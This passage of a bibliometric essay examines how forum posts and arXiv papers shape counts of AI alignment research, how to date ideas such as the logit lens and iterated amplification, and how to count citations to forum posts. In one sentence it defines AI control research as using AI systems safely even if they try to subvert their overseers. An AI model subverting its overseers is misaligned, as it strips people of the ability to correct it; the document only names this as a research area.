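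A paper that scores 75% may have a less than 75% chance of being about alignment, because about 30% of the training papers were alignment papers and the proportion in cs.AI was almost certainly much lower. When relevant papers are rare, even a small error rate can let in many irrelevant ones. If cs.AI held 50,000 papers on other subjects and the classifier wrongly accepted 5% of them, 2,500 of the 4,621 added papers would be mistakes. Without them, the share of posts would be about 43% instead of 29%. These error figures are made up, because Kirchner and colleagues don't report how many of the added papers were about alignment.

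The number of posts may also be wrong. The dataset includes some 28,000 LessWrong posts, which Kirchner and colleagues used only as a baseline for comparison. If one in twenty of these was alignment research that had never appeared on the Alignment Forum, the count would rise by about 1,400. Even with all of the classifier's papers included, posts would then make up about 40% of the total.

With the classifier's papers added, the fall after 2019 disappeared, and arXiv papers grew as quickly as forum posts. This supports the view that the fall came from incomplete collection, but a classifier that wrongly accepted a fixed proportion of papers would also produce a rising line if cs.AI as a whole was growing. Incomplete collection is still the most plausible explanation. Riedel and Deibel had warned that their coverage of 2020 was probably thin, because organisations hadn't yet listed their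 latest papers. Someone who saw only the first chart could have concluded that alignment researchers were abandoning arXiv for the forum.

These shares describe the field in early 2022. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 48 safety papers at the three conferences in 2022 and 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. Much of the growth came from people outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the researchers' list, compared with 150 of the 954 they could check in 2026. Newcomers without such ties are probably less likely to write on the Alignment Forum, so posts may well make up a smaller share of the field now than in 2022.

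### Theory on the forum, applied work on arXiv

Paper-only counts miss more of some subfields than others. Kirchner and colleagues grouped the posts and papers into five clusters by how similar their text was, then looked at the contents of each cluster to name it.

| Cluster | Subject | Works | Usual outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | Alignment Forum |
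| Value alignment | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | 670 | Alignment Forum |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, more than the 2,845 works in the main analysis, so they are only a rough guide to each cluster's share. On these figures, alignment foundations was the largest cluster, at about 31% of the field. It was also the oldest, according to Kirchner and colleagues, so a paper-only count is weakest for the work most likely to interest someone tracing an early idea.

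The clusters may partly reflect writing style rather than subject. SPECTER is designed to take a title and an abstract, but forum posts often have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues gave it the first few paragraphs instead. Some posts may have been grouped together because they open conversationally, as forum posts do. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of five clusters was also partly a matter of judgement.

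Even so, the conference figures fit the same pattern. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists 27 of its 2,328 safety papers, or about 1%, under agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an artificial agent should reason and make decisions. It lists 657 under interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. Only nine papers are on control, which is about using AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers, and only eight are on strategy and forecasting.

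The 1% and the 31% aren't directly comparable. Agent foundations is a narrower category than alignment foundations, and experimental work on language models has grown enormously since 2022. Much theoretical work is also unlikely to appear at machine learning conferences, whether or not anyone posts it on a forum. But a reader who knew only the conference figures could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone had worked on agent foundations, even though in 2022 theoretical work of this general kind was the largest part of the alignment literature that Kirchner and colleagues analysed.

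The missing work also belongs disproportionately to a few people. In the alignment foundations cluster, Stuart Armstrong had 154 works, Scott Garrabrant 95, Abram Demski 94, John Wentworth 57 and a pseudonymous writer called Diffractor 44. Together they account for up to 45% of the cluster, or somewhat less if they co-wrote some of these works. The leading researchers in agent alignment were Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, who publish mostly in academic papers. A database that omits posts would therefore keep nearly all of Levine's work but could miss most of Garrabrant's or Diffractor's.

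A useful correction needs a separate estimate for each subfield, because the share of work that a paper-only count leaves out varies between subfields. Suppose one subfield has 100 papers and 300 posts, and another has 300 papers and 100 posts. Each has 400 works, but a paper-only count makes the second look three times as large. Multiplying both counts by the same factor can't correct this. Half of all the works are posts, so the factor would be two, which gives 200 and 600, and the second subfield still looks three times as large.

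### Whether a post should count as much as a paper

All of these shares rest on counting one post as equal to one paper, which is hard to defend. Someone can write a post in an evening, while a paper may take a team several months. Kirchner and colleagues found that Alignment Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, whereas some arXiv papers had more than 60 authors. Part of that difference was technical, since some forum users could not add co-authors until 2019. Authors also sometimes spread one idea over a series of posts that would have made a single paper.

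The same difficulty affects comparisons between companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* uses 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The paper advises readers to discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two, because adding a paper to an index differs from publishing a post on a company's website.

One response is to give papers more weight. If a paper is worth *k* posts, the share of posts is

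$$s = \frac{P}{P + kA}$$

where *P* is the number of posts and *A* the number of papers. With Kirchner and colleagues' 2,138 posts, the results are as follows.

| Value of one paper, in posts | With the 707 arXiv papers | With the classifier's papers added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 29% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% |
| 5 | 38% | 7% |
| 10 | 23% | 4% |

None of these surveys measured *k*, and there is probably no single correct value, because some posts are brief comments on someone else's work and some papers make very small contributions. The choice of *k* matters a great deal for comparing the output of two subfields, but much less for tracing one idea. Nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a single post, and someone who misses that post gets the origin wrong whatever weight it has in a total.

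Another problem is that a paper-only count already includes the research in many posts, because a paper covers the same material. Kirchner and colleagues observed that people often cross-posted or announced blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum, and argued that leaving out the other sources was therefore unlikely to bias their analysis much. But authors announce arXiv papers there too, so the same research can appear as both a post and a paper. A paper-only count leaves out the research in posts that never became part of a paper, and none of the surveys measured how much of that research there is.

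Someone could estimate how much research a paper-only count leaves out by drawing a random sample of posts and checking whether each contains original research and whether a paper covers the same material. Suppose 80 of 200 sampled posts contain research with no corresponding paper. That is 40%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Applied to the 2,138 posts, that share would mean about 855 pieces of research that exist only on the forum. They would make up about 55% of the total with the 707 papers, or about 14% with the classifier's papers included.

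The sample should be larger for comparing subfields, because 200 posts split five ways leaves only about 40 in each. Volunteers at an AI safety information project still maintain Kirchner and colleagues' dataset as StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, so the posts don't have to be collected again. The volunteers warn that the dataset gives too much weight to material on doom and existential risk, which is another reason to sample each subfield separately.

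## Dating the first proposal of an idea

A random sample of posts can correct a total count, but it is unlikely to include the post that first proposed a particular idea. Finding and dating that post takes a separate five-step search.

1. Write down what counts as the idea. It may be a term, a claim, a method or a result, and each of these can have a different date.
2. Search backwards. Start with papers that use the idea, follow their references and footnotes to the oldest work they credit, then read that work's own links and the comments under it. Include reports and personal blogs as well as forums.
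3. Secure the date. Find an archived copy of the text, or another dated document that refers to it, and compare this with the date on the page.
4. Record the earliest text that meets the definition, with its address, the passage that states the idea and the evidence for the date.
5. Search the academic literature for older statements, including ones in different words.

People often return to the first step after the last because an older paper may meet only part of the definition, as happens with the logit lens.

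### Four definitions of the logit lens

The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. Inside the model, a list of 1,600 numbers represents each position in the text, and each layer adds a correction to the list. If *h* is the list and *F* the correction, then at layer ℓ

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

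After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by the output matrix, *W*, to get its scores (or "logits"). The logit lens leaves out the remaining corrections and goes straight to this final step. In the notation of *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*,

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling. Nobody has to train anything new, because the matrix is already part of the model.

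Nostalgebraist tried this on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early layer's top prediction for the next piece was "oreceptor". In later layers, the top prediction became "oregressive", which was correct.

The idea to be dated could be any of the following:

- the name "logit lens"
- the claim that GPT forms a rough guess at the next token partway through its layers and then refines it
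- the method of applying a trained model's own output layer to its earlier layers
- the broader practice of reading a prediction from any layer before the last

It is best to choose a definition of the idea before searching for its first proposal. Someone who chooses afterwards can make almost any text look like the origin by widening or narrowing the definition.

### Securing the date of the post

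For the first two definitions, the backward search is short because papers that use the logit lens usually name the post. The post appeared on LessWrong on 31 August 2020 at 2:47 UTC. It was still the evening of 30 August in New York, so a record should include the time zone, and a citation that is off by one day isn't necessarily an error.

The date on a web page comes from the website itself, but a web archive can provide separate evidence of when the text appeared. The best known, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, stores copies of web pages and records when it captured each one. If a copy contains the passage that states the idea, the passage was public by then, though the author may have published it months earlier.

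Two copies can do better. If a copy from time *a* lacks the passage and a copy from time *b* has it, the author added the passage to that page at some time *t* where

$$a < t \leq b$$

If a copy from 3 March lacks a passage and a copy from 20 June includes it, the passage was added within that period of about three and a half months. With only the June copy, there is no earliest date for the addition.

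Archives file copies by web address, so it's worth checking a post's LessWrong, Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong addresses separately. It's also important to read the archived copy, because some pages load their text or comments with scripts, and the archive may have saved only the page's frame. If no copy exists, anyone can ask the Wayback Machine to make one. The new copy will preserve the current text, but it won't show whether the post was edited before then.

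Links from other posts can help date a post when the archive has no early copy. LessWrong automatically logs these links, called pingbacks, and the list under *interpreting GPT* includes a post from 12 September 2020. This suggests that nostalgebraist's post was public within 12 days of its stated date. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the linking post's author could have added the link after publishing it.

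### Additions to the post, and to the paper

The additions to nostalgebraist's post need separate dates, but one of them has none. It reports a comparison that two commenters, algon33 and Gurkenglas, had suggested. In the original text, nostalgebraist compared each layer's guess with the model's final output and concluded that GPT discards its input almost immediately. The addition compares the layers with the input instead. By this measure, the change after the first layer is still fast but far smaller, and the model seems to preserve some rare words, such as "plasma", through the later layers.

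Someone tracing the idea that GPT preserves rare input words can't simply use the post's date, 31 August 2020. In the comments, a reader asked nostalgebraist to include the comparison, and nostalgebraist later replied that the addendum was up. The time stamp on that reply gives a much closer date.

The addition marked 17 May 2021 includes a variant of the method that, according to nostalgebraist, "dramatically helps with interpreting some models". The tuned lens paper cites "nostalgebraist (2020)" for the original method and "nostalgebraist (2021)" for an extension that keeps the model's last layer. It describes the extension as only partly successful on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Citing the two separately is good practice, since giving both the original's date would put the extension nine months too early.

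Preprints can also change after they are first posted. FAR AI, a research organisation, lists the tuned lens paper under 14 March 2023. A later version includes a test on Vicuna, a chat model released at the end of that month, so that experiment must have been done after the listed date. The arXiv server keeps a dated copy of each version, so changes to a preprint are easier to check than changes to a personal blog.

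### An older paper on BERT

Nostalgebraist's remark about not having seen the observation elsewhere is weak evidence about the literature, because it reflects only what nostalgebraist had read. A commenter later pointed out that an academic paper had presented "essentially the same technique" a few months before the post.

*Further Boosting BERT-based Models by Duplicating Existing Layers* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. BERT's output layer turns the model's last internal state into tokens. Kao and colleagues applied the same output layer to the states from every earlier layer, although it had not been trained on them. They called this "probing by output layer" and described it as a novel method.

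They fed the models sentences with no words missing and measured how many of the input tokens they could recover at each layer. For most of the models, they recovered more than 80% of the tokens from the intermediate layers. The main exceptions were the initial word representations, before any layer had processed them, and the larger version of BERT. In one example, they recovered "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" word for word from layers 8 and 9.

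The method matches nostalgebraist's in every way that matters for the third definition, since both apply the model's own output layer to earlier states and train nothing new. But Kao and colleagues recovered the input from BERT's layers, whereas nostalgebraist reported that GPT-2's layers "almost never look like the input" and instead resemble guesses about what comes next. Kao and colleagues also had a different purpose. They took their result to mean that each layer changes its input very little, so they tried duplicating layers to improve the model's performance.

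The first version of the paper dates from January 2020, about seven months before the post. The commenter cited it under a later title, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* A search for one title may miss records under the other. A later version may also include a method that the first did not, but the January version does describe this method, so the earlier date stands.

### Testing the date against early exiting

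The tuned lens paper classifies the logit lens as an early exiting technique, which takes a prediction from a layer before the last. Engineers use early exiting to save computation, since a model can often answer an easy example without running all its layers. The paper mentions two such systems, DeeBERT (2020) and CALM (2022).

If the idea is early exiting in general, it predates nostalgebraist's post, since Alain and Bengio trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of image models in 2016. But their method requires a new classifier for each layer. According to the tuned lens paper, other early exiting procedures require changes to a model's training, so they can't be used to analyse an existing model.

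In another near miss, *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (September 2019), van Aken, Winter and colleagues examined BERT layer by layer and argued that its internal states were as informative as its attention weights, which show how much each word draws on the others. They used probing tasks, in which a researcher typically trains a small classifier to detect a specific kind of information. Kao and colleagues contrast their approach with this kind of probing because a trained probe's results depend partly on how well it was trained.

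The definition therefore decides the date.

| What counts as the idea | Earliest text found | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prediction from any layer before the last | Alain and Bengio | 2016, possibly earlier |
| Applying a trained model's own output layer to earlier layers | Kao and colleagues | January 2020 |
| The claim that GPT forms a guess midway and refines it | *interpreting GPT* | 31 August 2020 |
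| The name "logit lens" | *interpreting GPT* | 31 August 2020 |

The second row probably gives the best date for when the method first became public. The last two rows are more useful for studying how it entered research on GPT-style models. How to divide the credit is a separate question.

### Why a search that starts on forums can miss older papers

A database search may miss a forum post and begin with a later paper. Searching forums first finds the post but can still miss older work that the post doesn't cite. Forum posts don't have to go through a referee who might know the older work, and their authors may not have looked for it.

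Searching backwards through citations can miss the first proposal because it only reaches works that someone along the chain has cited, and nostalgebraist couldn't link to a paper they hadn't seen. Later papers may then repeat the attribution. The tuned lens paper says that nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens. This is true of the name and the work on GPT-2, but a reader could easily think it also covers the method.

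Searching for the name doesn't help either, because Kao and colleagues wrote seven months before anyone had used "logit lens" in this sense, and their title is about duplicating layers. A better query describes the operation. Here, it could combine "output layer", "hidden states" and "BERT", with results limited to work from before September 2020 so that later papers on the logit lens don't crowd out the older ones.

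The academic search should also cover related models and papers with other purposes. A search limited to GPT-2, or to work on interpretability, could miss a paper that used BERT and was mostly about performance. It is safer to call a text "the earliest found" than "the first". Keeping a list of the queries also lets someone else extend the search.

### Calculating the uptake lag

The uptake lag is a simple subtraction:

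$$L = t_{\text{adoption}} - t_{\text{first}}$$

Choosing the two dates is difficult. The tuned lens paper cites three works from 2022 that used the logit lens to interpret the weights of language models. Geva and colleagues posted theirs on arXiv in March, and Dar and colleagues in September. Millidge and Black published the third as a LessWrong post on 28 November. The tuned lens paper followed on 14 March 2023.

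The table gives the lag to two of these signs of adoption from three possible starting points.

| Starting point | To Geva and colleagues, March 2022 | To the tuned lens paper, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues, January 2020 | 26 months | 38 months |
| *interpreting GPT*, August 2020 | 19 months | 30 months |
| Geva and colleagues, March 2022 | 0 months | 12 months |

Suppose someone wants to know how long researchers took to produce a refined version of the logit lens. If their database lacks the original post and they count from Geva and colleagues' paper, they get about a year, which makes the field look quick to build on new methods. Counting from the post gives two and a half years. The zero in the last row is a worse error, since academic adoption looks instantaneous only because the first adopter was counted as the source.

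The lags are longest when counted from Kao and colleagues, but those lags may not measure uptake of that paper. If the later researchers learned the method from nostalgebraist's post, the 26-month lag is how long the method had been public, and the 19-month lag is how long the post took to reach this group of papers. A lag is most informative when it is counted from a text the adopters cite.

Even the 19 months should be read as a maximum, because the tuned lens paper doesn't claim to list every earlier user. The figure also depends on which date is used for a paper. Using the date of Geva and colleagues' conference presentation in December 2022, instead of their preprint's, would add about nine months.

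Adoption on the forum was faster. The September 2020 link came from another of nostalgebraist's own posts, but the pingbacks also include *Transparency and AGI safety*, posted on 11 January 2021. If that post contained the link from the start, someone was discussing the logit lens on LessWrong within about four and a half months. Forum users and academics can therefore take up the same idea at quite different speeds, and an average of their lags would be hard to interpret.

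### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks too difficult for a person to judge directly. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gets answers from copies of the current model and combines them. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the person repeats the process with the improved model.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, appeared on arXiv in October 2018. Christiano had been developing its method on his blog since at least February 2016, when he published a proposal called ALBA. That proposal already had the central loop of amplifying a weak but trustworthy system, using the result to train a stronger one, and repeating. A post on "capability amplification" followed in October 2016. The name "iterated distillation and amplification"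 was in use by March 2018, when it appeared in a guest post by Ajeya Cotra on the same blog.

As with the logit lens, the date depends on how the idea is defined. The loop goes back at least to February 2016. The 2018 paper reported the first experimental results in this sequence, testing the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Dating the whole idea by the paper would place the loop about 32 months too late.

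Those 32 months are the time the idea took to become a paper. They aren't an uptake lag in the usual sense, because Christiano wrote the posts and co-wrote the paper. Measuring uptake by others would require finding the first work by people outside this group that used the method.

The Alignment Forum republished many of Christiano's blog posts in a sequence that began in late 2018, after the paper came out, and the copies carry the dates of republication. The copy of "Capability amplification" is dated January 2019, more than two years after the original. Someone who checked arXiv and the Alignment Forum but not the blog would wrongly conclude that the paper came first and the posts explained it afterwards.

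The choice of date also changes whether the proposal came before or after related academic work. The 2018 arXiv paper describes iterated amplification as closely related to expert iteration, a method in which a game-playing model learns from the results of its own search and then searches better. Expert iteration was introduced under that name in a 2017 paper, so iterated amplification came later if dated by the arXiv paper but earlier if dated by the ALBA post. The earlier date doesn't make it the origin of expert iteration, which relies on an outside signal such as winning the game. Iterated amplification has no such signal, and the difference is large enough to treat them as separate ideas.

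### When the post and the paper appear together

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors posted the first part of *Risks from Learned Optimization* on the Alignment Forum on 31 May 2019, and the paper appeared on arXiv only five days later, on 5 June. The paper describes mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, possibly a different goal from the one its designers trained it on.

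Someone who found only the mesa-optimisation paper would date the idea five days late, which wouldn't affect any reasonable measure of uptake. Dating by papers alone is therefore sometimes accurate enough, and the error depends on how each author chose to publish. Subtracting a standard allowance, such as two years, from the date of every alignment paper would be a mistake, because two years is about right for iterated amplification but far too much for mesa-optimisation.

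The five days apply only to the text and its terminology. People associated with MIRI had already discussed a similar worry under the name "optimization daemons". Someone dating the underlying concern would have to go back further and decide how much of the later argument those discussions contained.

### Other errors in dating

Counting a vague anticipation as the first proposal tends to make the date too early. Nostalgebraist remarked that GPT's behaviour was reminiscent of Universal Transformers, an earlier design whose layers can be seen as gradually refining a guess. That idea resembles the claim about GPT, but it doesn't include the method of reading each layer through the output matrix. Christiano's writing on "approval-directed" agents, which began in 2014, resembles iterated amplification in some ways but doesn't set out the full training loop. A useful test is whether someone with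 only the older text could carry out the method or state the claim. If not, the text belongs in the notes as a possible influence.

Silent edits can make an idea look older than it is. On a blog with no public version history, an author can add a paragraph to an old post that appears to anticipate someone else's result, and later readers may be able to detect the change only through an archive. Most authors who make such edits are just correcting or clarifying their work, but the new text still carries the post's original date.

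A reader who gives up on a dead link and accepts the next-oldest text may date an idea too late. Even after the website has gone, the reader can still look up the old address in the Wayback Machine. Linked material can also stop working while the post survives. Nostalgebraist's post links to an online notebook where readers could run the method, and a commenter later reported that changes to a software library were affecting it. If a result appears only in a notebook, the notebook should be archived too, preferably with its output, since the code may no longer run.

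An author may work out an idea months before publishing it and share a private draft with colleagues, who then use the idea. The draft doesn't change the first-proposal date, which is based on public texts, but it can make an uptake lag look implausibly short or even negative. The best course is to record the author's account of the draft separately, along with any emails or dated files that support it. Conversations leave even less evidence. In the tuned lens paper, the authors thank nostalgebraist for discussions that led to the work, so nostalgebraist's post wasn't the only way the idea reached them.

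When an idea is rediscovered independently, a history can have every date right and still wrongly imply that one text influenced another. Kao and colleagues and nostalgebraist each presented the technique as new, and nothing in either text suggests that one borrowed from the other. The tuned lens paper notes that Din and colleagues had proposed a fairly similar method at the same time. In such cases the older text has priority by date, but the gap between the two is an uptake lag only if the later authors knew of the earlier work. Before calculating a lag, a tracer should look for a citation, an acknowledgement or some other sign that they did.

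## Counting citations to a forum post

Citation databases miss some citations to the forum post that proposed an idea, and some papers use the idea without listing its source. A careful count therefore requires searching both the reference lists and the full texts of papers.

1. List every form in which a paper might refer to the post, including its title, the author's real name and pseudonym, and its address on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and mirrors such as GreaterWrong.
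2. Search reference lists for each form, and collect the citing papers from every record that the databases hold for the post.
3. Search full texts for the term that the post introduced, in all its spellings.
4. Combine the results and remove duplicates.
5. Read a sample of the papers to see how many use the idea and how many only mention it.
6. Report a range, along with the queries and the date of the search.

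### Searching by address, title and name

Scopus is useful for the second step because its REF field searches the text of reference lists, whether or not Scopus has indexed the cited work. Bickley, Kousha and Thelwall (2019), in *Can the impact of grey literature be assessed?*, used it to look for citations to 97,150 UK government documents published between 2013 and 2017. They found that titles made poor search terms. A search for the title of one report, "Ahead of the curve", returned 1,288 results, almost all of them false. A search for the report's web address returned one result, which was correct.

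Searching by web address can also overcount citations, because a search for a short address also matches longer ones that begin the same way. One document, whose address ended in "publications/2012", appeared to have more than 3,900 citations for this reason. For 50 cited documents, Bickley and colleagues counted citations by hand, then divided the smaller of the automated and manual counts by the larger. The average was 0.82 for Scopus and 0.71 for a similar search of Google Books. They call this precision, but missed citations lower it as much as false ones do. They ran the manual check in the same databases, so it probably reveals little about references that give no address.

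LessWrong addresses are easier to search for because each contains a code unique to the post. The code for *interpreting GPT*, the logit lens post, is `AcKRB8wDpdaN6v6ru`. The post's GreaterWrong address contains the same code, and its Alignment Forum address should too, because that site shares LessWrong's database. A shortened address for the post drops part of the title but keeps the code. Searching for the code alone should therefore find references to any of these copies, and to copies in the Wayback Machine, whose addresses include the original one.

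The code is also less likely to break across two lines. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) gives the post's full LessWrong address, but a line break in the PDF splits the site's name. A search for the code should still find this reference, which a search for the site's name could miss. Bickley and colleagues had similar trouble in Google Books, where line breaks and stray hyphens disrupted long addresses.

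References that don't include a URL have to be found by searching for the title or author. "Nostalgebraist" is a useful search term because hardly anyone else uses the word, but it also returns citations to the writer's other posts and to the 2021 extension of the logit lens. Title searches need to allow for some error. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, a medical study, used approximate matching to link references to database records because an exact search would often have failed on small typographical differences.

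In *A systematic method for identifying references to academic research in grey literature*, Bickley, Kousha and Thelwall (2022) describe a rule for searching full texts that looks for the lead author's last name within 200 characters of the title, in either order. They designed it to find academic research cited in government documents, but it should also work for forum posts if the author's pseudonym replaces the last name.

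### How papers refer to the logit lens post

As of late 2026, Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex provide no verified citation count for *interpreting GPT*. The references show why they are hard to match to the post.

Kongmanee gives the fullest entry, with author, title, site, year and URL. A 2026 survey of agentic language models gives only a URL in a footnote. Course notes from Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, attribute the method to "an anonymous blog post", but the Northeastern course reading list *Week 1* credits nostalgebraist by name. An audio version of *interpreting GPT* describes the piece as a post on the Alignment Forum.

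| Where the reference appears | Author given | Title given | Site given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kongmanee, 2025 | nostalgebraist | "interpreting gpt: the logit lens" | LessWrong |
| Survey of agentic language models, 2026 | None | None | LessWrong, in the address only |
| LessWrong post testing a rival method, 2026 | nostalgebraist | "Interpreting GPT: The Logit Lens" | LessWrong |
| Bau Lab's course notes | "anonymous" | "Interpreting GPT: the logit lens — LessWrong" | LessWrong, as part of the title |
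| Audio version of *interpreting GPT* | nostalgebraist | "interpreting GPT: the logit lens" | AI Alignment Forum |

Only two of these are academic papers, so the table shows the variants but not how common each one is. Searching by name and title together would find three of the five. Finding the survey's footnote requires a search by address.

Searching for citations by the site's name is especially unreliable. Kongmanee cites eleven forum posts and labels nine of them "AI Alignment Forum", but two of those nine have LessWrong addresses. One entry lists two people by their full names and a co-author by the username "beren". Another gives the address of a Google document for a report on eliciting latent knowledge, so anyone counting citations to that report would also need to search for the document's address.

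### Searching for the term itself

A full-text search can find papers that use the logit lens but don't cite the post. The term has at least three spellings. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) spells it as one word in the title and two in the subtitle, while *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses "Logit-Lens". Many search engines ignore hyphens and capital letters, but "LogitLens" needs a separate query.

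Google Scholar is the obvious place for this search, but it shows at most 1,000 results per query. Searching one year at a time helps when a popular term exceeds that limit.

A researcher then searches each result's footnotes and reference list for the post's code, its title and "nostalgebraist". If none of them appears, the paper uses the term without citing the post. Nobody seems to have published a count of such papers for the logit lens. The number could be large, because authors often stop citing a source once its method becomes standard.

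Full-text searches also return papers that contain the term only in the reference list, as part of the post's title. These papers belong in a count of citations, but they aren't evidence that anyone used the method.

### From search results to a range

The same paper may appear in the results as a preprint and as a conference paper, sometimes under different titles. The safest way to find duplicates is to compare DOIs and arXiv numbers first, then look for similar titles by the same authors. Even a single reference list can contain a duplicate. Kongmanee lists one paper by Burns and colleagues twice, as a 2022 preprint and as a 2023 conference paper. Someone who counted reference entries would credit the Burns paper with two citations from Kongmanee instead of one.

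Reading the citing papers shows what each citation is for. Kongmanee applies the logit lens to GPT-2 to count the layers between the model's first correct prediction and the layer where that prediction stops changing. Another paper might only mention the logit lens once in a list of interpretability methods. The instructions for Webometric Analyst, a program for collecting web citations, warn users to filter out bibliographies, adverts and self-citations. For a forum post, self-citations include those from the author's later posts.

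Someone with 80 papers can read them all, but a longer list may require a random sample. Suppose a search finds 400 papers, and 65 of 100 sampled papers use the method. That suggests about 260 of the 400 use it, with a margin of error of about 32 papers at 95% confidence. The result also depends on how the reader distinguishes using a method from mentioning it, so a second person should classify some of the same papers.

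The low end of the range could be the number of papers that both list the post and use the method. The high end could be the number that list the post or name the method. Reporting both numbers lets readers choose the one that fits their question.

### When a post later becomes a paper

When a forum post also has a paper version, researchers usually cite the paper instead, since it is easier to import into reference software and referees are more likely to accept it. Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI appeared on the Alignment Forum in May 2020 and on arXiv that December. Kongmanee cites the arXiv version, so the citation adds nothing to the post's count.

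Some authors keep citing the post. For *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, Arrebola (2017) interviewed academics who had repeatedly cited London School of Economics (LSE) blogs. One cited his own posts even when a journal article was available, because he used them as "glorified footnotes" to expand on the published study. Another had cited a post because a large project's findings were slow to appear in journals. Citations to a post may therefore refer to material that the paper leaves out, or predate the paper.

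The two counts can be combined if both versions present the idea and the aim is to count papers that draw on it. A paper that cites both should count once. If *A* is the set of papers citing the post and *B* the set citing the paper, the combined count is

$$|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B|$$

Suppose 40 papers cite a forum post, 90 cite its paper version and 15 cite both. The combined count is 115. If a database gives only the totals of 40 and 90, the combined count could be anywhere from 90, if every paper that cited the post also cited the paper version, to 130, if none cited both.

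Combining the citation counts of the post and the paper makes sense for mesa-optimisation, because the two appeared within days of each other and share their text. It makes less sense for iterated amplification, because the 2018 paper added experiments and some authors may cite it only for those. Someone who wants to know how many researchers relied on a post should keep the counts separate in both cases.

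Nostalgebraist apparently never turned the logit lens post into a paper. The tuned lens paper is by other researchers and proposes a different method, so its citations shouldn't be added to the post's. Many papers that cite the tuned lens paper may not use the original logit lens at all.

### Estimating what both searches missed

The overlap between the two searches can give a rough estimate of how many papers both missed. *No one data source captures all*, which used this approach to count maternal deaths in Indonesia, explains that ecologists first used it to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are already marked.

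Suppose a reference search finds 60 papers and a full-text search finds 50, with 30 papers in both. These numbers are invented. Together, the searches have found 80 different papers. The reference search found 30 of the 50 papers in the full-text results, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all the relevant papers, then the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each search and *m* is the number found by both. About 20 papers would have escaped both searches.

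This formula tends to give estimates that are slightly too high when the numbers are small. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses an adjusted version by Chapman:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)}{m + 1} - 1$$

With the same invented numbers, this gives 99. The usual formula for its sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 84 to 115, so the estimate is quite uncertain even under ideal conditions.

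Both formulas assume that the searches are independent, meaning that a paper's appearance in one doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other. This is rarely true. Both searches can easily find a freely available preprint, and both may miss a paper behind a paywall. For the logit lens, the searches also overlap because any paper that lists the post by its title contains the words "logit lens" and can match the full-text search too. Counting only papers that use the term in their main text would reduce this effect.

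When the same papers are easy for both searches to find, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are really 140 relevant papers, but 40 of them are in journals that neither search can reach. Independent searches of the other 100 could still find 60 and 50 papers with 30 in both, and the formula would still give 100. More generally, if being found by one search makes a paper *r* times as likely as average to be found by the other, then

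$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{r}$$

where *N* is the true total. In this example *r* is 1.4, which explains why the estimate is 100 instead of 140. The difficulty is that nobody can work out *r* from the two searches alone.

The estimate can also be too high if authors tend to cite the post or use its term but not both, because the overlap is then unusually small. Missing five of the 30 shared papers when matching the two lists would reduce the overlap to 25 and raise the estimate to 120. Ten irrelevant papers in the full-text results would also raise it to 120, so duplicates and false matches need to be removed before the calculation.

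*Evidence of anticipatory forest use behaviours under policy introduction*, a plan for a literature review, reports a test on 24 known works in which following citations found 17 and a text search found 12. Together they found 20, so nine must have turned up in both. The simple formula gives a total of 22.7, slightly below the true 24. With so few works, the difference could be chance. But two of the four missing works, an organisation's report and an old conference paper, had no DOI and weren't in any of the databases. Both searches missed them for the same reason, so the searches weren't independent.

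More elaborate models can allow for some dependence between searches, especially when there are three or more, but their estimates may differ. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* reports that Rücker and colleagues applied two models to each of two medical reviews. The models estimated that the first review had missed 82 or 127 articles and the second 140 or 188.

For the invented example, a sensible report would give the 80 papers found and an estimate of about 100, with a warning that the true total is probably higher. The estimate doesn't cover papers that neither cite the post nor use its term, because neither search could have found them.

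### Citations to blogs and grey literature in other fields

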